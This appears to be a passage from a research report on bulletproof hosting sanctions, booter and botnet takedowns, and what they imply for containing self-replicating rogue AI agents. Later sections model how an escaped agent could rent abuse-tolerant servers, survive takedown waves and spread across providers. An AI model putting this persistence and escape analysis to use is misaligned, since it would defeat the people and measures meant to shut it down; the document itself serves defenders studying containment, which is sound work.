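Western governments have recently put much more pressure on hosts. In May 2025, the European Union sanctioned a British-registered host and its owners. News of the plan had leaked twelve days earlier, and Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* (2025) found that the host had been reorganising since April. It reappeared under a new name with minimal disruption, although Recorded Future found that most of the infrastructure could still be traced to the old company (quoted in KrebsOnSecurity, 2025).

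The new business lasted about a year. NameOcean's *When a Rebrand Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that Dutch financial investigators raided it on May 22, 2026, and describes it as dismantled. The raids probably interrupted its service more than sanctions did, because sanctions alone don't shut down a host's servers.

The United States sanctioned a Russian hosting company in July 2025. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*, Russian police had already arrested two of the company's leaders over a drug marketplace on its servers, and a third was managing the company in their absence. The Record reports that the American and British governments later sanctioned a front company for the same host. This suggests that the first sanctions had not shut it down.

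In November 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned another Russian host. The National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* says that its operator had enabled cybercrime for almost a decade. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes* attributes more than $62 million in losses to crimes that relied on the operator's companies, with 42 victims in 21 states. No court has tested these allegations.

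The host was still working five months after the sanctions. In late April 2026, its operator disappeared from the forums where he did business. A Russian court record shows that he was under house arrest in a financial fraud case. Intel 471 had been tracking 2,240 of his customers' web domains and checked which were still active in June.

| Customers' domains in June 2026 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
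| Active on the host's known servers | 1,156 | 51.6% |
| Active elsewhere | 283 | 12.6% |
| No longer active | 801 | 35.8% |

This is a rare direct measurement of whether customers moved or stopped. About half did neither, and their sites stayed up, possibly because somebody else was maintaining the servers or the servers needed little maintenance. Some domains that appear to have moved may be on servers that belong to the same host but that Intel 471 had not identified.

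It is harder to say how many of the 801 inactive domains disappeared because of the arrest. Phishing sites are often short-lived, and Intel 471 gives no figure for how many domains normally disappear in two months. Some customers may also have switched to new domains. The share of criminals who stopped could therefore be much smaller than 36%.

In the latest action, in October 2026, American authorities took over a host's main web address, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026). In CyberScoop, Kapko (2026) cites TRM Labs' estimate that this host had received almost a fifth of that year's crime-linked payments to all the hosts TRM Labs tracks. TRM Labs cautions that losing a web address does not show that the operator has stopped working or that customers have lost their servers.

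The payments also suggest that this host relies on a few large customers, a weakness that was not visible in MaxiDed's supply chain. A single Russian drug marketplace accounted for nearly 44% of the direct payments the host received in 2026, and a sextortion scheme for another 17%. If those shares are typical of its income, closing the marketplace could hurt the host more than seizing the host's own web address did.

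Intel 471 expects the pressure to redistribute customers among hosts more than to reduce their number. New hosts have appeared since July 2025, and at least one is allegedly run by a former reseller for the operator who disappeared. These new hosts may be less reliable and easier to investigate than the old ones. Some established hosts may start accepting only customers referred by someone they know, which would exclude newcomers without contacts.

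### What such a host could supply to an AI agent

There is little public evidence that bulletproof hosts supply the hardware that large models need. The MaxiDed study, Arnold's history of the trade and Intel 471's review of the market in 2026 all describe servers for websites, spam and control traffic, and none mentions GPUs. Some hosts may still offer them. The MaxiDed records end in 2018, before there was much demand for running language models, and researchers may not have looked for GPUs.

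MaxiDed's prices also suggest that its servers were a different class of machine from those that run large AI models. Its customers typically paid $146 a month for a dedicated server. That amount would rent one A100 for three to six days at the prices Palisade Research reported. A hypothetical frontier model needs 63 chips, and the $733,000 that all of MaxiDed's customers spent in its best year would have rented them for only 17 to 28 weeks.

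A host that wanted to serve AI agents could rent GPUs from lawful providers and sublet them, as MaxiDed's merchants did with ordinary servers. With MaxiDed's 54% markup, one A100 would cost about $260 to $520 a week, so an agent would need to earn considerably more than one renting directly. The merchant might want a larger markup, because it would risk losing access to much more expensive equipment if the provider objected. Far fewer companies rent out such chips than small servers, so the oversupply that made MaxiDed hard to disrupt might not exist for GPUs.

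An agent that bought its inference would need only a small server, which these hosts sell. At MaxiDed's median price, a virtual server where abuse was allowed cost about $8 a week, compared with $168 a week to run M2.5 at the advertised rate. Even a large increase in hosting prices would have little effect on whether such an agent broke even.

Hosting has more effect on how long each copy lasts. In MaxiDed's riskiest category, customers typically rented servers for 31 days at a time, and providers shut down 19% of them early. At that rate, a server would have about a 28% chance of surviving six consecutive rentals. The median customer who lost a server lost six days' rent, or roughly $34 at the median price. An agent with some savings could afford that. The agent in the blogging example, with a surplus of $32 a week, would lose slightly more than a week's surplus each time, before paying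 for a new server and the work of setting it up.

Criminals can change hosts easily, which therefore makes defenders' work harder if the agent needs only small servers. Closing one host might interrupt the agent for a few days or weeks, and judging by the Intel 471 figures, many customers would not notice any interruption. But an interruption would be more dangerous to an agent than to the botnet operators who used McColo. They could wait for months while their infected machines sat idle at no cost. An agent with no income would still have to pay for every hour it spent looking for a new host, unless it could shut itself down and reliably start again.

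A host that barely covers its costs may close without warning or keep the rent that customers have paid in advance. A host may also be under surveillance. For more than two years, police could watch MaxiDed's dealings with its customers on a server that the company thought was private. An agent can't go to prison, but records of such dealings could show investigators which servers it had rented and which accounts had paid for them.

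## What happened after takedowns

Police and technology companies can seize a criminal service's servers or its domains (the web addresses through which customers reach it), arrest the people who run it, warn its customers, or clean the infected devices it depends on. Large operations usually combine several of these, which makes it hard to tell what worked. The announcements also come out on the day of the action, before anyone can know how long the effect will last. After McColo lost its internet connection, for example, spam took four months to recover.

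The best measurements concern booters, services that carry out attacks for hire, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Many customers just want to beat an opponent at an online game. Police have acted against booters repeatedly over the past decade, and researchers can count the attacks without the operators' help.

### How researchers estimate the effect

Many booters use reflected attacks. The booter sends a short request to somebody else's server but forges the victim's address as the sender's, so the server sends its much longer reply to the victim. To count these attacks, researchers run honeypots, machines that look like suitable servers but record the victim's address without passing the attack on. Honeypots miss other kinds of attack, so researchers also collect the running totals of attacks that most booters display on their websites as advertising. Booters could invent these totals,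 but they mostly pass statistical tests for made-up numbers and fall at the same times as the honeypot counts.

A simple comparison of the weeks before and after a takedown would be misleading. Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, found that attacks grew by about 1% a week from mid-2016 to early 2019, so a takedown that merely held them steady for ten weeks would have left them almost 10% below the trend. Attacks also rise and fall with school holidays. The team, led by the same Ben Collier who studied the boredom of running criminal services, therefore fitted a model of roughly this form:

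$$\ln \mathbb{E}[Y_t] = a + bt + s_{m(t)} + d\,I_t$$

Here $Y_t$ is the number of attacks in week $t$, $a$ sets the starting level, $b$ is the growth trend and $s_{m(t)}$ is the usual effect of that month. $I_t$ is 1 during the weeks when an intervention may have had an effect and 0 otherwise. The estimated proportional change in attacks during those weeks is $e^d-1$. For an FBI operation in December 2018, $d$ was −0.393, which means 32% fewer attacks than the model predicts without the operation.

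The method has no control group, and Collier and colleagues looked for unusual falls in attacks before matching them to events. About a dozen police actions and court cases took place in under three years, so a fall with another cause could easily coincide with one of them. Differences between countries make coincidence less likely. When Dutch police led an operation against a booter called Webstresser, attacks fell in most of the countries studied but rose by 146% in the Netherlands, apparently in revenge.

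### Actions against booters from 2016 to 2018

The number of attacks fell significantly five times, according to the model. The last column of the table gives the size of each fall multiplied by its length in weeks. This is how many weeks a complete stop in attacks would have had to last to prevent as many of them.

| Event | Date | Fall in attacks | Duration | Equivalent complete stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
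| Hacking forum closes its booter section | October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 weeks |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS | December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 weeks |
| Webstresser seized, alleged administrators arrested | April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai botnet, and other events | October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and arrests three operators | December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 weeks |

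By this measure, the most effective action was removing the forum section where booters advertised. The forum's owner did this after a phone call with an FBI agent, and nothing was seized. Customers could no longer easily find a booter or compare notes about which ones worked.

Webstresser was the largest booter when police arrested its alleged administrators in four countries, but the market recovered within weeks. The December 2018 operation had a much longer effect. It took seven booters offline, including two of the three largest, and the third ended up with about 60% of the market. Growth resumed in March, when one of the closed booters came back under a similar name.

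*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) studied the same operation and found a smaller fall, possibly because its data covered only four months and it did not adjust for the season. It also found that three days after the seizure, one seized booter had a new domain among the world's million most popular. Somebody had registered the domain in June and left it unused, and the researchers' login from the old site still worked there.

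The court cases are harder to interpret. The fall around the Mirai sentencing was the deepest of the five, but other disruptions happened at about the same time, and the effect varied a lot by country. Collier and colleagues conclude that reports of court cases have no consistent effect.

Advertising may have been the best value for money. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent only a few thousand pounds on adverts that told people searching for booters that attacks were illegal. Attacks on British addresses, which had been growing throughout 2017, stopped growing while the adverts ran, even as attacks on American addresses grew faster than before. British attacks began growing again within a few months of the campaign's end, and similar adverts in other European countries had mixed results.

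### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

The next big operation was much larger. On December 14, 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time. Police arrested six people in the United States and one in Britain. On May 5, 2023, the authorities seized another 13 domains from 11 booters, nine of which they had already targeted in December.

Vu, Kristoff and colleagues had unusually good data for *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) because they worked with the police and hosted the page that visitors to a seized domain saw. They also compared four separate counts of attacks. The last column below shows their model coefficients converted to percentages.

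| Source of the count | Weekly attacks before December seizures | Weekly attacks after | Simple fall | Fall estimated by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge honeypots | 45,000 | 25,000 | 44% | 39% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 | 40,000 | 50% | 43% |
| NETSCOUT, a network security company (attack types typical of booters) | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30% | 16% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 18% | 13% |

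All four estimates are statistically significant but imprecise. The data from the Cambridge honeypots are compatible with a fall of anywhere between 3% and 62%. Around Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable takedown, the Cambridge count also fell by 37% and NETSCOUT's by 18%, about as much as after the seizures a year later. The other two counts showed no significant fall around Christmas 2021. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound on the seizures' effect.

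The effect lasted six weeks at most, whatever its true size. Vu and colleagues say that attacks took about as long to recover in 2018. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier study's figure of 10 weeks, although its figures for individual countries ranged from three to nine weeks. The May 2023 seizures had no measurable effect on attacks.

The booters themselves recovered even faster. Of the 48 seized in December, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 seized in May returned, typically within two days. The nine that lost domains both times seem to have become better at recovering, since in May they typically had a working site an hour after registering a new domain.

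Booters that returned on new domains after the December takedowns had 80% to 90% fewer visits than on their old domains, although most of the new names were nearly identical. Attacks still recovered, partly because new booters appeared. Two booters that carried out more than half of all self-reported attacks also survived both operations.

Police also tried to damage trust. The National Crime Agency set up fake booters that let people register and then told them they had been dealing with the police. These sites drew about 7,000 visits over two months, most of them in a brief burst. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* explains that the main aim was to make customers worry that the next booter they tried might belong to the police too. Forum users did warn each other about the fake sites, and fewer people claimed that booters were legal than had five years earlier. But the U.S. Justice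 Department's later announcement, *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown*, acknowledges that booters have continued to proliferate.

### Botnets and malware services

A botnet can take longer to rebuild than a website. In January 2021, police in several countries took over the servers of Emotet, a botnet that installed other criminals' malware for a fee, and then used its own update system to remove it from infected computers. Emotet returned that November, when the operators of another botnet, TrickBot, began installing it on machines they already controlled. The recovery took about ten months, far longer than any booter in these studies needed, but it also shows how much surviving business partners can help.

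Since 2024, police have repeatedly acted against such services through Operation Endgame, an international campaign against the malware that ransomware gangs use to get into companies. In the June 2026 round, police froze money and servers and cleaned infected websites (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*). In the next round, in November, police from nine countries seized 235 servers and 257 domains and cleaned 681 websites (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*).

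Police targeted one password-stealing service in both rounds. Less than five months after the June seizures, they dismantled 102 servers connected to it. The service may have rebuilt, or the June action may have missed part of it. Counts of seized servers measure how much the police did, but nobody appears to have published a before-and-after measurement comparable to those for booters.

On March 19, 2026, American authorities seized domains and servers belonging to Kimwolf and three other botnets, while Canadian and German police targeted the people suspected of running them. The available figures for this action are confusing. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) reports over three million infected devices, mostly household equipment such as routers, cameras and video recorders.

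The internet company Cloudflare (2026) counts the very large attacks that it blocks, those above one terabit per second.

| Quarter of 2026 | Attacks above one terabit per second |
|---|---|
| January to March | 130 |
| April to June | 805 |
| July to September | 251 |

Cloudflare (2026) suggests in its third-quarter report that the recent fall may reflect the action against the four botnets. But that action came at the end of the first quarter, and a sixfold rise followed. If the seizures caused the later fall, they took more than three months to do so, and the total after that fall was still almost twice what it had been before the seizures.

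An arrest fits the timing somewhat better. Canadian police arrested Kimwolf's alleged operator on May 20, according to Krebs on Security (2026), and SecurityWeek's *Canadian Man Arrested for Operating Kimwolf Botnet* adds that the United States is seeking his extradition. Cloudflare also mentions a 21-country operation against booters as a possible reason for a general decline after April. Three quarterly totals can't separate these explanations, and Cloudflare does not estimate what would have happened without any of these events.

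Smaller attacks became more common. Cloudflare blocked an average of about 5,300 network attacks an hour in the first half of the year and 8,200 in the third quarter, and new botnets were still appearing. Competition between botnets helps explain this. Kimwolf slowed a little after researchers disclosed the security flaw it used to spread in January 2026, but Krebs on Security (2026) reports that several other botnets then copied its methods and competed for the same vulnerable devices. When botnets compete this way, closing one leaves more devices for its rivals unless somebody also fixes the devices.

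### Dark-web markets

Closures of drug markets on the dark web had similarly brief effects. In Operation Onymous in 2014, police closed several of these markets at once. According to Collier and colleagues, a study by the criminologists David Décary-Hétu and Luca Giommoni found that the number of active dealers fell for around two months, drug consumption fell by less, and the trade showed no long-term effect.

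Drug buyers also seem to react differently to court cases. Isak Ladegaard found that highly publicised sentences increased the markets' revenue, perhaps because more people learned about the markets from the news coverage. A message that deters teenagers from attacking each other's internet connections may do little to deter someone who already knows that buying drugs is illegal.

### Why some effects lasted longer

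Seizing infrastructure had the least effect where it was easy to replace. A booter can buy a new domain within hours, while Emotet needed access to a new supply of infected machines. Losing customers was harder to recover from. The forum closure had the longest effect on booters, although it took none of their servers offline, and the booters that returned after December 2022 had a small fraction of their previous visitors.

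Arrests usually happen alongside seizures, so it is hard to tell how much they contribute. Collier and colleagues leave open whether arrests are needed to make a takedown last, though an arrested operator can't reopen immediately. After the Webstresser arrests, attacks stayed lower for only three weeks. Who the police arrest may matter more than how many people they arrest. In their conference slides, Collier and colleagues recommend targeting the people who manage booters' servers, since few others would want such a tedious job.

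Repeated takedowns might plausibly work, but there is little evidence for this so far. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only the less committed operators. That would explain why the May 2023 seizures achieved so little, since most of the booters seized had already shown they could recover. Further takedowns might eventually make those operators quit too, or might just give them more practice at recovering.

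### When the operator is an AI agent

A takedown affects an AI agent differently from a person. Of the 48 booters seized in December 2022, 23 never came back. Police had arrested only seven people, so most of the operators who left must have had reasons other than arrest. One wrote in a chat channel that the income was risky and that more police action was coming, and another put the booter's source code up for sale. People like these have other ways to make a living and a lot to lose.

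An agent can't be imprisoned. It might still give up if it judged continuing pointless, or if its training had made it reluctant to break the law, but defenders couldn't count on either. If fear of arrest explains many of the 23 departures, more agents than people would try to return after a comparable operation.

However, the agent's customers and partners could still be afraid. If an agent's service lost 80% to 90% of its income after a takedown, in line with the fall in visits to the returning booters, it would still break even only if it had previously earned five to ten times its running costs. At MiniMax's advertised rate for M2.5, that is $840 to $1,680 a week. Income might fall by less than visits, since the most loyal customers are probably the most likely to follow a service to its new address.

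There may also be a person to arrest. Qu and colleagues describe several ways a self-supporting agent could share its earnings with its developer. In one, all the copies use a single wallet that the developer can also draw on. In another, each copy keeps its own wallet and pays the developer a kind of tax. They expect agents with such arrangements to appear before fully independent ones, because developers have a financial reason to build them. A developer who receives the money can be traced and punished like any other criminal. If the developer can also stop the agents, as with a shared wallet, they are not entirely rogue.

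Qu and colleagues doubt that the law would deter everyone, because some people might release an agent as an experiment or for ideological reasons. They suggest courts should be able to freeze an agent's funds and that people who materially help or profit from it should remain liable. They warn against treating the agent as a legal person in a way that would let its makers avoid responsibility.

Human criminals can wait out a takedown more easily than an agent could. Someone who loses a botnet can live on savings, take an ordinary job or stay in a country that won't extradite them, and start again a year later. Emotet's operators could stop for months and still know how to run a botnet. An agent would have to keep paying for hardware or shut itself down. While stored as a file, it couldn't detect that an account had expired or look for new customers.

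Software can also fail to detect a takedown. Months after the December 2022 seizures, one automated customer was still sending about 500 requests a day to a booter that no longer existed, repeatedly ordering attacks on the same few targets. Vu and colleagues think it was probably a reseller. A modern AI agent ought to do better, but it would have to work out from error messages whether it faced a technical fault, an unpaid bill or a police operation.

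Investigators could also learn more from seizing a copy of an agent than from arresting a person. They could examine the copy's files and run it repeatedly to see how it behaves, whereas a suspect can refuse to talk. If the copy's memory included payment records or the locations of other copies, one seizure could lead to many more. But any surviving copy has the same skills as the seized one, while an arrested expert can be very hard to replace.

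### How often defenders would have to act

The persistence condition treats shutdowns as a steady stream, but police operations come in waves. Suppose that one wave removes a share $f$ of an agent's copies and that the survivors double in number every $D$ days. The population is back at its old size after

$$D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)$$

days. If copies double every week, the agent recovers from losing half of them in 7 days, from losing 90% in about 23 days, and from losing 99% in about 47. Improving a takedown from 90% to 99% would therefore only double the time it bought.

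The booter seizures of December 2022 and May 2023 were 142 days apart. Takedowns at that interval, each removing 90% of an agent's copies, would keep the population from growing over time only if it took more than about 43 days to double. This calculation assumes that the surviving copies always have enough money and machines to keep growing, which the evidence on criminal income makes doubtful. But it suggests that occasional large operations would be poorly suited to containing an agent that copied itself quickly. Routine measures, such as a cloud company closing accounts every day, would matter more.

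A small group of survivors could still die out by chance. In the simple model of independent copies, the formula for a single copy extends to $n$ survivors, which all die out without lasting successors with probability

$$\left(\frac{\lambda_{\text{takedown}}}{\lambda_{\text{spawn}}}\right)^{n}$$

provided that the spawn rate is the higher of the two. If it is twice the takedown rate, the chance falls from 50% for one survivor to about 0.1% for ten, unless they share a wallet or a model supplier.

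### Could dispersed copies be eliminated?

Some people who study AI risk think that even agents of roughly human ability would be hard to eliminate once they had spread, because defenders would have to find nearly all the copies. They compare such agents to hacker networks and insurgent groups, which have often survived expensive attempts to destroy them. They don't necessarily expect the agents to become powerful. An agent could remain at large with a tiny share of the world's computing power, far behind the companies that develop AI.

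Old malware offers some support. In September 2026, police and the security company CrowdStrike disrupted Sality, a botnet that had been active since 2003. Its infected computers passed instructions to each other, so there was no central server to seize. At the end it had over 15,000 infected computers (TechRadar, *A botnet running for 23 years with over 15,000 endpoints*). Vu and colleagues cite two similar cases. Millions of computers were still infected with Conficker years after defenders had cut it off from its operators, and many routers remained compromised two years after another botnet, VPNFilter, was disrupted.

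Such conventional malware, however, can run unnoticed on a neglected computer for years because it needs hardly any memory or electricity. A capable AI model needs hardware that is much harder to overlook. The comparison works better for small models that might one day run on household devices, but even there, defenders can sometimes remove many devices at once. On November 2, 2026, Google said that it and other companies had dismantled a botnet of more than 1.3 million television boxes, and Krebs on Security reports that the action probably also cut the botnet off from over 10 million other compromised systems.

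In another respect, old malware makes stopping an agent look easier than it might be. Most of the computers Conficker infected were harmless once they lost contact with its operators, because they no longer received instructions. A copy of an agent that ran its own model could keep making decisions without an operator.

Qu and colleagues argue that cloud companies, platforms and governments would not prevent self-supporting agents from existing, because an agent could spread across providers and countries and pay its own way. They write that central control "affects prevalence, not existence", and that even rare agents could do disproportionate harm, as early malware and botnets did.

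The first part of that reply is true in a fairly weak sense. No police force has eliminated spam or booters either, and defenders can rarely prove that nothing is left. But control can do more than make agents rarer. If defenders shut copies down faster than new ones appear, every line eventually dies out. In the same simple model, one original agent then leads to an average total of

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda_{\text{spawn}}/\lambda_{\text{takedown}}}$$

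copies, including itself. With a spawn rate at 80% of the takedown rate, that is five copies. A few lines would grow much larger before they ended, and they could still do damage in the meantime.

However, some agents would always remain if people kept releasing them or they kept escaping. If one new agent was released or escaped each week, and each copy faced shutdown at a rate of 0.5 a week and made new copies at a rate of 0.4 a week, there would be about ten copies at any given time. The number would stop growing at a level that depended on how often new agents got loose. Preventing releases and escapes would therefore reduce the number as surely as finding the copies would.

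Qu and colleagues emphasize prevention over punishment. They suggest watching for unusual patterns in how programs rent computing power, making fully automated participation more expensive, and requiring proof that a customer is human where it matters most. These measures would affect every copy that needed the same service, including copies nobody had found. They would also inconvenience lawful agents, which already do much ordinary business, so companies may be reluctant to adopt them before a rogue agent has caused serious trouble.
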